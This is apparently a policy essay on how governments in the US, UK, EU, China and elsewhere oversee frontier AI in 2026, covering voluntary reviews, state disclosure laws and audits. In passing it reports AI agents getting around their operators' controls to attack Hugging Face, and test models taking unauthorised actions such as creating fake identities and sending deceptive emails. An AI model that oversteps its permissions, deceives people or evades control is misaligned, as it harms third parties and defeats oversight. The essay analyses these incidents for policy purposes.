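OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it received approval for a broad launch by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group that often criticizes Trump, but Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also uses the term "de facto licensing".

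They have a point, since OpenAI would have broken no rule in the June order by launching on schedule but would have taken a large commercial risk. But the delay lasted only 12 days, and the government has not publicly refused any model permanently. If it believed a model was too dangerous to release, it would still have to rely on export law or persuasion.

Officials finished the framework in early August and presented it to the leading companies at the White House, but did not publish it. Most of what is known comes from people familiar with the briefing, as reported in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, although one of these people said that it does not clearly define either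 condition. A group of officials from different agencies carries out the review. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but there is much less reason to hide which models are covered or what happens when one fails. Smaller developers complain that they can't tell whether they are eligible for review, and they worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" products.

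The framework also reportedly leaves out open-weight models. This seems backwards, because review before release matters most for models whose weights can't be recalled once downloaded. The likely reason is that the US government can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek take part and doesn't want to burden the American companies competing with them.

Another weakness is that the tests happen late. The government reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, which makes the tests more realistic, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during the developer's own tests, well before such a review would have started. The developer's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model during the 30 days, which would partly address this problem. This would be a rare example of a government restricting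 internal deployment, though it would apply only to companies that volunteer and only for a month.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* confirms that the review was still voluntary in mid-November, when a Democratic congressman was promoting a bill to make it mandatory.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

After a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers, the White House chose a second voluntary measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

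The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. These cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems they were not supposed to reach.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
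3. An independent outside auditor that checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The design is sensible, and it covers training, which some laws do not. The internal team would do much the same job as a DSA compliance team. Such a team might have helped OpenAI make sense of the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

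But the Accord is one page long and creates no legal duties. It sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or withhold it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

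The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to enforce the commitment indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that this could include a company that publicly promises audits and then skips them. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes this arrangement because it gives the government some leverage without a licensing system. It would work best against a company that did nothing at all, since one that hired an undemanding auditor and wrote itself easy standards would have kept its word. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the body that negotiates with the companies, which is a little awkward.

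The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has no power over companies beyond what its members' agencies already had.

On 3 December the Force and the six companies met and agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

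So the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check them against. A good auditor could help write better standards, but it would then be applying standards it had helped write. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord could also face challenges under competition law. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and private plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A statute could permit companies to cooperate on safety, which a voluntary accord cannot do.

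### Can the federal government test frontier models?

All these arrangements need people who understand the models. The government's civilian testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute and since renamed twice, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that in November the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. One director served for only days in April, and the next for a few months.

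A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $10 million in under two hours. The government can do more than the centre's budget suggests, because the NSA also tests models and has far more money, but the NSA's work is secret and concentrates on hacking. Closer contact with the White House might bring the centre more funding, as some people quoted by the Associated Press hope, but it would also make the centre's reports harder to believe when they cleared a company the White House favoured or condemned one it disliked.

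Since the summer, the centre has published, with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, ten useful but voluntary practices for dealing with agents that get around their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and telling the government. In June, OpenAI's staff saw an alert but let the evaluation continue instead of shutting the activity down.

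### What California, New York and Illinois require

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois borrowed its definitions and main duties. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the three laws look like a deliberately coordinated set, in which California supplies the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits.

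Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does if so, who reviews the decision to release the model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them.

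The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if the incident threatens someone's life. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel as well. These provisions are among the most detailed in the full text published by AGORA. They may also be among the most valuable, because a developer's own engineers are more likely than state officials to notice that something is wrong.

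SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The law therefore puts a disaster that seriously injures 51 people in the same category as human extinction, and it doesn't require more caution about extinction. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition also excludes a gradual transfer of power to AI.

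California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own framework, which gives some legal force to a promise not to release a model above a certain level of danger. But the company can change the framework, and it has up to 30 days after a major change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore weaken the framework, release the model and publish the change afterwards. The attorney general could then seek a penalty only if the company had been dishonest or had broken the new version.

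New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from SB 53 mainly in requiring companies to disclose incidents within 72 hours and in letting a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with the kind of continuous supervision that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend for AI companies. The new office's power to write rules could matter a lot, because the office can respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature.

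The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, giving the state's lawyers grounds to challenge a release. The final version dropped this ban. An earlier draft had also required outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that legislators removed that requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

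Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a redacted version of their report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

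The auditors will check whether a company follows the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. The law firm Akerman compares this to securities law, which makes a company disclose the truth about its shares and lets investors decide whether to buy them. Unlike an investor, though, a member of the public who reads that a company's safeguards against engineered viruses are weak can't opt out of a pandemic.

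None of the three laws lets a state halt a model, and at least in California this was deliberate. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS describes this as one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and the newer state bills all left it out. CSIS concludes that the toughest proposals have failed and that the laws that passed mostly reflect what the industry was already doing. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Making publication compulsory still helps, because a company under pressure from competitors can no longer simply stop publishing its framework.

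### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has tried several times to block state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a national law that would override state laws and create no new regulator. Congress had not enacted such a law when AGORA compiled its entry on the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

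An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, which is harder because no federal statute covers frontier safety. The threat to funding may be more effective, particularly in states still considering a law.

The companies have a fair complaint about facing different deadlines and definitions in every state. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing California to let developers follow federal incident reporting rules instead of the state's, if the federal rules are at least as strict. The White House outline would remove the state duties without replacing them with comparable federal ones.

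### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

The two sides will probably argue at length over whether the attack was foreseeable. The alert in June should help the state, as should staff's existing knowledge of the agents' message board. OpenAI can answer that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate in such an attack before, but the next company will not be able to say this. If the state wins, developers will have a much stronger reason to act on early warnings, although they may also become more careful about what they write down.

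The suit concerns an incident that did limited damage. It has not stopped anything so far, and cases of this size usually take years. It matters for catastrophic risk mainly because a court may have to decide what a careful developer should have done, and no American statute currently sets out that standard in any detail.

### Britain's tests without a law

Britain has one of the best government testers of AI models but no frontier AI law. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the hacking tests on OpenAI's newest models, has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. The previous Conservative government founded it in 2023 and said it was not a regulator. AISI examines models by agreement with their developers and was given no power to demand a model, fine a company that refuses, or delay a release.

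This has worked better than one might expect. Companies get expert testing that they would struggle to buy, and the institute can publish results that embarrass them. But the arrangement depends on goodwill, which is most likely to run out when the institute finds a problem serious enough to delay a profitable launch.

The institute also had an accident in July 2026, during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos was responsible for 17 of them. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. Any government that wants to check dangerous models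 itself will need to run similar tests and will take on some of the same risk.

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and it repeated the idea in the King's Speech after winning the election. In 2025 ministers postponed the bill. They said they preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI where people use it, so that, for example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in hospitals. That is a reasonable way to handle a bad diagnosis, but it doesn't cover a model that its developer is still testing, because no hospital, bank or school is using it yet.

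### China's rules, standards and emergency plans

China has more binding AI rules than the US federal government does, though most of them concern what chatbots tell the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, these services need clearance before they launch, a form of approval regulation. The regulator also removes products that break the rules, and in the first stage of a 2025 campaign it took action against more than 3,500 AI products.

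The assessments have mostly been about content. A national standard lists 31 kinds of risk that companies should test their models for, among them speech that undermines the state, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. A model could pass all of these tests and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, much the same gap as in the EU's AI Act.

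Chinese officials take the more extreme risks seriously on paper. The AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that a national standards committee published in 2024 and updated in 2025, discusses weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government added AI safety to its national emergency response plan, which also covers disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics. Since January 2026, China's Cybersecurity Law has called for stronger monitoring of AI risks. Planning for an AI emergency is a good idea that most Western laws neglect. But the Chinese texts cover this only very briefly, and they don't explain who would order a data centre to shut down, or on what evidence.

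The written rules probably understate Beijing's power, since a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse an informal request from the authorities. The Chinese government could therefore stop a domestic model more easily than the US government could. But it has allowed companies like Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot to publish the weights of their best models, and it cannot recall weights once they are published.

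### Summits, the United Nations and talks between Washington and Beijing

International efforts initially emphasized catastrophic risk. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This promise comes closer to a rule for stopping than any other international commitment so far, but each company sets its own levels and no one can enforce it.

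The later summits moved away from catastrophic risk. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. India called the 2026 meeting the "AI Impact Summit". CSIS observes that the discussions now focus on investment, adoption and national sovereignty over AI. This is partly because more countries take part, and many worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

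The United Nations has started by assessing the evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year on AI's opportunities and risks, along with a regular meeting at which governments discuss AI policy. The panel may not recommend particular policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. The panel resembles the UN's climate panel, whose first report in 1990 came two years before a climate treaty and much longer before any binding limits on emissions. AI is moving too fast for that timetable, but governments still lack the agreed account of the danger that a treaty would need.

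An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any of this, because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful quite soon. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might easily mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation.

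Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

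## Are states tempering the risk instead of addressing it?

Most governments would defend this record as a sensible start on a new problem. Their critics see a substitute for action. They think governments are tempering the risk, which means reducing its lesser or more visible parts without gaining the power to prevent the catastrophe itself. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments say that AI could cause a catastrophe.
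2. Most of their measures make companies disclose what they are doing about it, and let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. Few of the measures give a public body both the power to stop a dangerous system and a duty to use that power.
4. The measures reduce lesser harms and relieve the political pressure for anything stronger.

If all of this is true, the worst outcomes stay about as likely as before, while fewer people demand that anyone prevent them. The argument depends heavily on the claim that weak laws reduce political pressure. A weak law is tempering if it lets legislators move on to other issues, but it could instead be a first step toward a stronger law.

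### Grand warnings and modest measures

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues make much of the case that states are tempering the risk instead of addressing it, in an article about the AI policy initiatives of autumn 2023, such as the Bletchley summit. Officials said humanity had reached a turning point and might suffer irreparable harm. They then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes, which the article calls "vastly out of sync" with the problem officials had described.

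The article asks who sets the agenda for frontier AI, who decides where companies deploy it, and who benefits. It considers these questions deeper than the ones about testing that took up much of the summit. They matter most for a gradual transfer of power to AI and its owners, which a government could fail to notice even if it tested every model. The article does not conclude that governments should have worried more about extinction.

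David Krueger, a computer scientist, spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. This is a high estimate from one expert, but he has first-hand experience of such an institute.

Governments have warned about the risk. In September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of an "existential threat" a few months later. Formal agreements are more cautious. The Bletchley Declaration warns of catastrophic harm but does not mention extinction. The critics are right that governments have admitted that catastrophe is possible, but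 a government could fairly reply that it never signed a promise to prevent extinction.

### Does international law require more?

Both speeches appear in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which argues that states have a legal duty to act, whatever they have promised. The article draws on the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, which holds that when harm could be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying prevention. It argues that this has become a general principle of international law and combines it with the right to life, which in human rights law obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Experts generally agree that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero, so on this argument states must regulate to reduce it, even though nobody knows how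 large the risk is.

The argument has legal difficulties. Lawyers still dispute whether the precautionary principle binds states that have not agreed to it. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to settle the question in 1998, and in 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend toward treating the principle as binding. The countries that matter most are also hard to take to court. China has never ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the committee that monitors it.

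A duty to reduce a risk does not specify by how much, so a government could pass a disclosure law and say that it had complied. Judges have sometimes filled such a gap. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels. The court could take that figure from years of agreed climate science, but AI safety has no equivalent figure.

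Druzin and colleagues also argue that existing rules do not deal with extinction at all, which is less true than it was. The EU's AI Act does not mention extinction, but the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess loss of control. Druzin and colleagues describe President Biden's 2023 order as limited to matters such as fraud, disinformation and cybersecurity, but it defined the models it covered partly by their potential to help make weapons or evade human control. Their argument is stronger for the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but has no specific provision on existential risk.

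### Railways and steamboats

Governments have been slow to control dangerous new industries before. In *Prosumer Law and Network Platform Regulation*, Marsden (2018) compares internet platforms with the English railways and telegraphs of the 1840s, and finds that governments have regulated networks for hundreds of years, "generally unsuccessfully". But in *AI Co-Regulation*, the slides for a later talk on the EU's AI Act, Marsden calls the Railway Regulation Act of 1844 the dawn of modern regulation and describes trains and trams as incredibly safe. Both judgements can be right, because trains and trams took decades to become safe.

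The *Railway Regulation Act, 1842*, published in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board of Trade, a government department, send an inspector to a new railway line and postpone its opening. Most AI regulators lack a comparable power. Companies had to give notice before opening a line, and forfeited £20 a day if they opened one without doing so. They also had to report serious accidents within 48 hours, whereas California normally allows AI developers 15 days.

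But this power applied only to the opening of a line. Once trains were running, inspectors could investigate a crash and recommend changes, but not order them. For decades they recommended three measures: signals interlocked with the points, a rule allowing only one train at a time on each section of track, and brakes that worked automatically along the whole train. Many companies put these off because of the cost. Parliament made them compulsory only after the Armagh disaster of 1889, which killed 88 people according to *We've Seen This Before*, a post on the transport blog Freewheeling.

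American steamboat regulation fits the tempering argument more closely. In 1838 Congress required owners to have their boilers inspected, but the law did not define a safe boiler and the owners paid the inspectors. Boilers kept exploding. In 1852 Congress set pressure limits and created a federal inspection service that could refuse a boat its certificate, and deaths then fell. The 1838 law only tempered the risk for 14 years, but it turned out to be a first step towards addressing it.

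In both industries, a strong law replaced the weak one only after many people had died, and governments could not learn from extinction in that way. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review essay comparing AI with these industries, warns that self-assessment may achieve little unless regulators have strong enforcement powers and their own expertise. It notes that OpenAI's own testers missed many capabilities of GPT-4 that emerged after its release.

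### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, which included testing new models, sharing information about dangers and protecting unreleased model weights. Apple made the same commitments in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point on an indicator only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

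The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Companies averaged 17% on the commitment to protect model weights, one of the lowest results, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it.

The scores probably understate what companies did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and some of the others hardly applied to companies that mostly use other people's models. The companies that matter most also scored better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

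Even so, nobody outside these companies can tell whether a promise was broken or kept in secret, which is a serious fault in a public commitment. A high score is also hard to interpret, because a company may have promised only what it already intended to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role, and allow the public to check them, for example through a report after six months. The White House's 2026 Accord on Super Intelligence improves the checking by requiring each company to hire an outside auditor, but it is no more precise about how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

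### What companies' own safety frameworks require

Both the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 rely on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. If the frameworks are strict, it matters less that governments have set no limits of their own.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

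They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

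The ceiling makes it harder for a company to argue that a better framework is impossible, because a competitor has usually already written the missing part. But it also shows that no company has a good answer for nearly half of the benchmark. The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries. The Accord on Super Intelligence also concentrates on governance, with its internal teams, auditors and board committees, so it could raise these scores quite a lot without improving companies' risk analysis.

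All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, although leading developers had promised at the Seoul summit to define such limits. Instead of safeguards against loss of control, most frameworks described research that the company hoped to do. Companies often said only that they "may consider" pausing development.

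Several companies measured their risk against that of their competitors. A cautious company does achieve little by withholding something that a rival already sells, but if two companies each promise only to be no more dangerous than the other, both can keep the promise while becoming more dangerous together.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company is doing 18% of what it should. A careful company with a short framework might score lower than a careless one whose good lawyer drafted a thorough one. The grades also involve judgement, and one of the graders was involved in the earlier work that produced the benchmark. Nuclear power had decades to develop the practices that set the standard. The frameworks have changed since they were graded, partly because of the new laws.

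The vague wording is a better guide than the scores to what those laws can achieve. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a company whose framework says it "may consider" a pause can carry on without breaking it. The critics are therefore right that companies set their own limits, and if anything their claim is too generous, because many of those limits are too vague to restrict what a company does.

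Some people in the industry agree that the risk should not be managed this way. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that if changes to individual companies' self-regulation matter so much, that is "a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing". *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the weakening of voluntary policies as a coordination problem. It argues that neither goodwill nor transparency can fix this, because a company that keeps strict rules still has to compete with companies that don't.

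### Is disclosure a first step?

Defenders of disclosure laws say that publishing a safety framework will produce the evidence needed to write a better law. They do not claim that it will stop a catastrophe.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 a year after it passed, develops this defence. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a way to avoid both acting on thin evidence and acting too late. California trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they hold most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Public bodies then check what the companies say. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

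The report is mainly a guide for people implementing the law, and it does not measure whether models have become safer. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives the companies' reports.

So far, governments have been better at trusting AI developers than at verifying their claims. SB 53 requires no outside audit, and Illinois will not require one until 2028. Most of the useful evidence about frontier AI in 2026 came from Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and voluntary disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than from legal requirements. The European Commission did receive legally required incident reports, but not enough to give an overall picture.

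It is too early to judge whether disclosure laws work, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. But the events of the summer changed some experts' minds about how freely companies should be able to decide what to disclose. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, more information about internal deployment, and a government response plan, all before the next major incident.

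### Should governments build capacity before they regulate?

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two other members of the same institute, make a more ambitious case for holding back. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend lavishly on the ability to regulate well later. They want governments to start building that ability immediately because AI might transform society within ten years, nobody knows exactly how, and a competent regulator takes years to build.

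They give good examples of rules that came too soon. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers almost immediately made mostly obsolete. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

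Winter and Bullock also answer the precautionary argument that Druzin and colleagues rely on. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit, so it seems that governments should forbid advanced AI. But AI might also prevent extinction by helping to stop a pandemic or a nuclear war. The stakes would then be infinite on both sides, and the argument would no longer show whether governments should forbid it.

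This is a good objection to banning AI forever, but a weaker one to delaying it. Suppose that AI could remove every other risk of extinction, and that these risks add up to 0.05% a year. A ten-year delay would then add about 0.5 percentage points of risk. If safety research during the delay cut the risk of extinction from AI from 5% to 4%, the delay would remove twice as much risk as it added. If the research cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, the delay would add five times as much risk as it removed. These figures are invented and leave out all of AI's ordinary benefits, but they show that the answer depends much more on how large the risk is and whether time would reduce it than on infinity.

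The capacity argument does not fit well with what governments are doing. Winter and Bullock want them to spend almost unlimited money, on the grounds that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. The American government's civilian testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, and Britain's budget is larger but still limited. Washington has avoided regulation, as the argument advises, but has mostly ignored its advice to prepare.

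Preparation also has to include legal powers. Winter and Bullock favour flexible ones, such as rules that take effect only when a specified danger appears. They accept that a stronger response could become necessary if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are emerging. They wrote this in April 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face three months later seems enough of a warning for states to prepare such powers.

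### Have governments already gone beyond tempering?

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline within a day, and then delayed a launch by OpenAI. Officials in Washington and London test models before release, and Winter and Bullock note that they sometimes test them together. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model. Governments can therefore stop a dangerous system, at least for models on the market.

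Officials can stop a model, but none of the European or American measures obliges them to act once it reaches a stated level of danger. The US commerce secretary chose to act against Anthropic but was not required to. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A new airliner cannot carry passengers until officials certify it, whereas a new AI model can launch if officials do nothing.

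Officials will come under great pressure not to act, because a model dangerous enough to stop will probably also be valuable, and the evidence against it will probably be incomplete. A duty to act would give a nervous official some protection, and would give the public grounds to complain if the official did nothing.

Any one country may also be limited in what it can do. Koonin (2026) distinguishes rules on the domestic use of AI, which are broadly feasible, from global control over the development of more capable systems, which would be much harder to verify than earlier controls on technology with military uses. If this is right, some states temper the risk more because they are unable to address it than because they are unwilling. But this limit does not explain why a country that is home to most of the leading developers has given itself so few legal powers over them.

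### Has the pressure for stronger laws fallen?

The claim that weak measures relieve political pressure is the least convincing part of the tempering argument. SB 53, California's disclosure law, has not relieved that pressure. It led to two more disclosure laws, in New York and Illinois. New York's added an office that can write new rules, and Illinois's added compulsory audits. After a summer of incidents, members of Congress proposed mandatory reviews, daily penalties and emergency shutdown powers. California also sued OpenAI.

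There is some evidence that states are tempering the risk instead of addressing it. The Illinois bill would limit developers' liability in exchange for disclosure. The White House responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary accord, and it has also tried to override the state laws. New York and California both dropped stronger provisions before passing their laws. But the industry fought those provisions anyway, so it is not clear that the weaker laws displaced stronger ones, since legislators might otherwise have passed nothing.

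It is also unclear whether the measures have reduced lesser harms, so some of them may not even be tempering the risk. The DSA has not visibly reduced Meta's scam problem, and the frontier AI laws are too new to judge.

The critics are therefore mostly right about the present. Governments have warned of catastrophe, but they have let companies decide how much risk to accept and have given no Western official a duty to intervene. The critics have not shown that regulation will stop there. The more serious worry is that AI regulation will improve as slowly as the steamboat law, which took 14 years to become effective, or the railway laws, which took 47.

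### Is extinction the wrong target?

Other critics think that governments already pay too much attention to extinction. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Mueller calls artificial general intelligence an illusion that distorts policy. Mueller attributes the fear of it to three mistaken beliefs: that a machine's intelligence can be general and unlimited, that machines will have goals and a survival instinct of their own, and that great intelligence would give them power over the physical world. Mueller would regulate particular uses of AI instead.

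The argument about physical power is the best of these. Models run on computers that people own, in buildings that need electricity and repairs, and a model with a clever plan still needs a way to carry it out. But much of the world now runs on software, and models can also act through people, as they tried to do with deceptive emails in the British tests in July.

The point about goals is weaker than it looks, because Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control requires only that a system pursue its score in unintended ways, not that it want anything in the human sense. The attack on Hugging Face can be explained without assuming that the agents involved felt ambitious. The risk of misuse does not depend on any of Mueller's three mistakes, because a terrorist who gets help with a pathogen supplies the goal and does the physical work.

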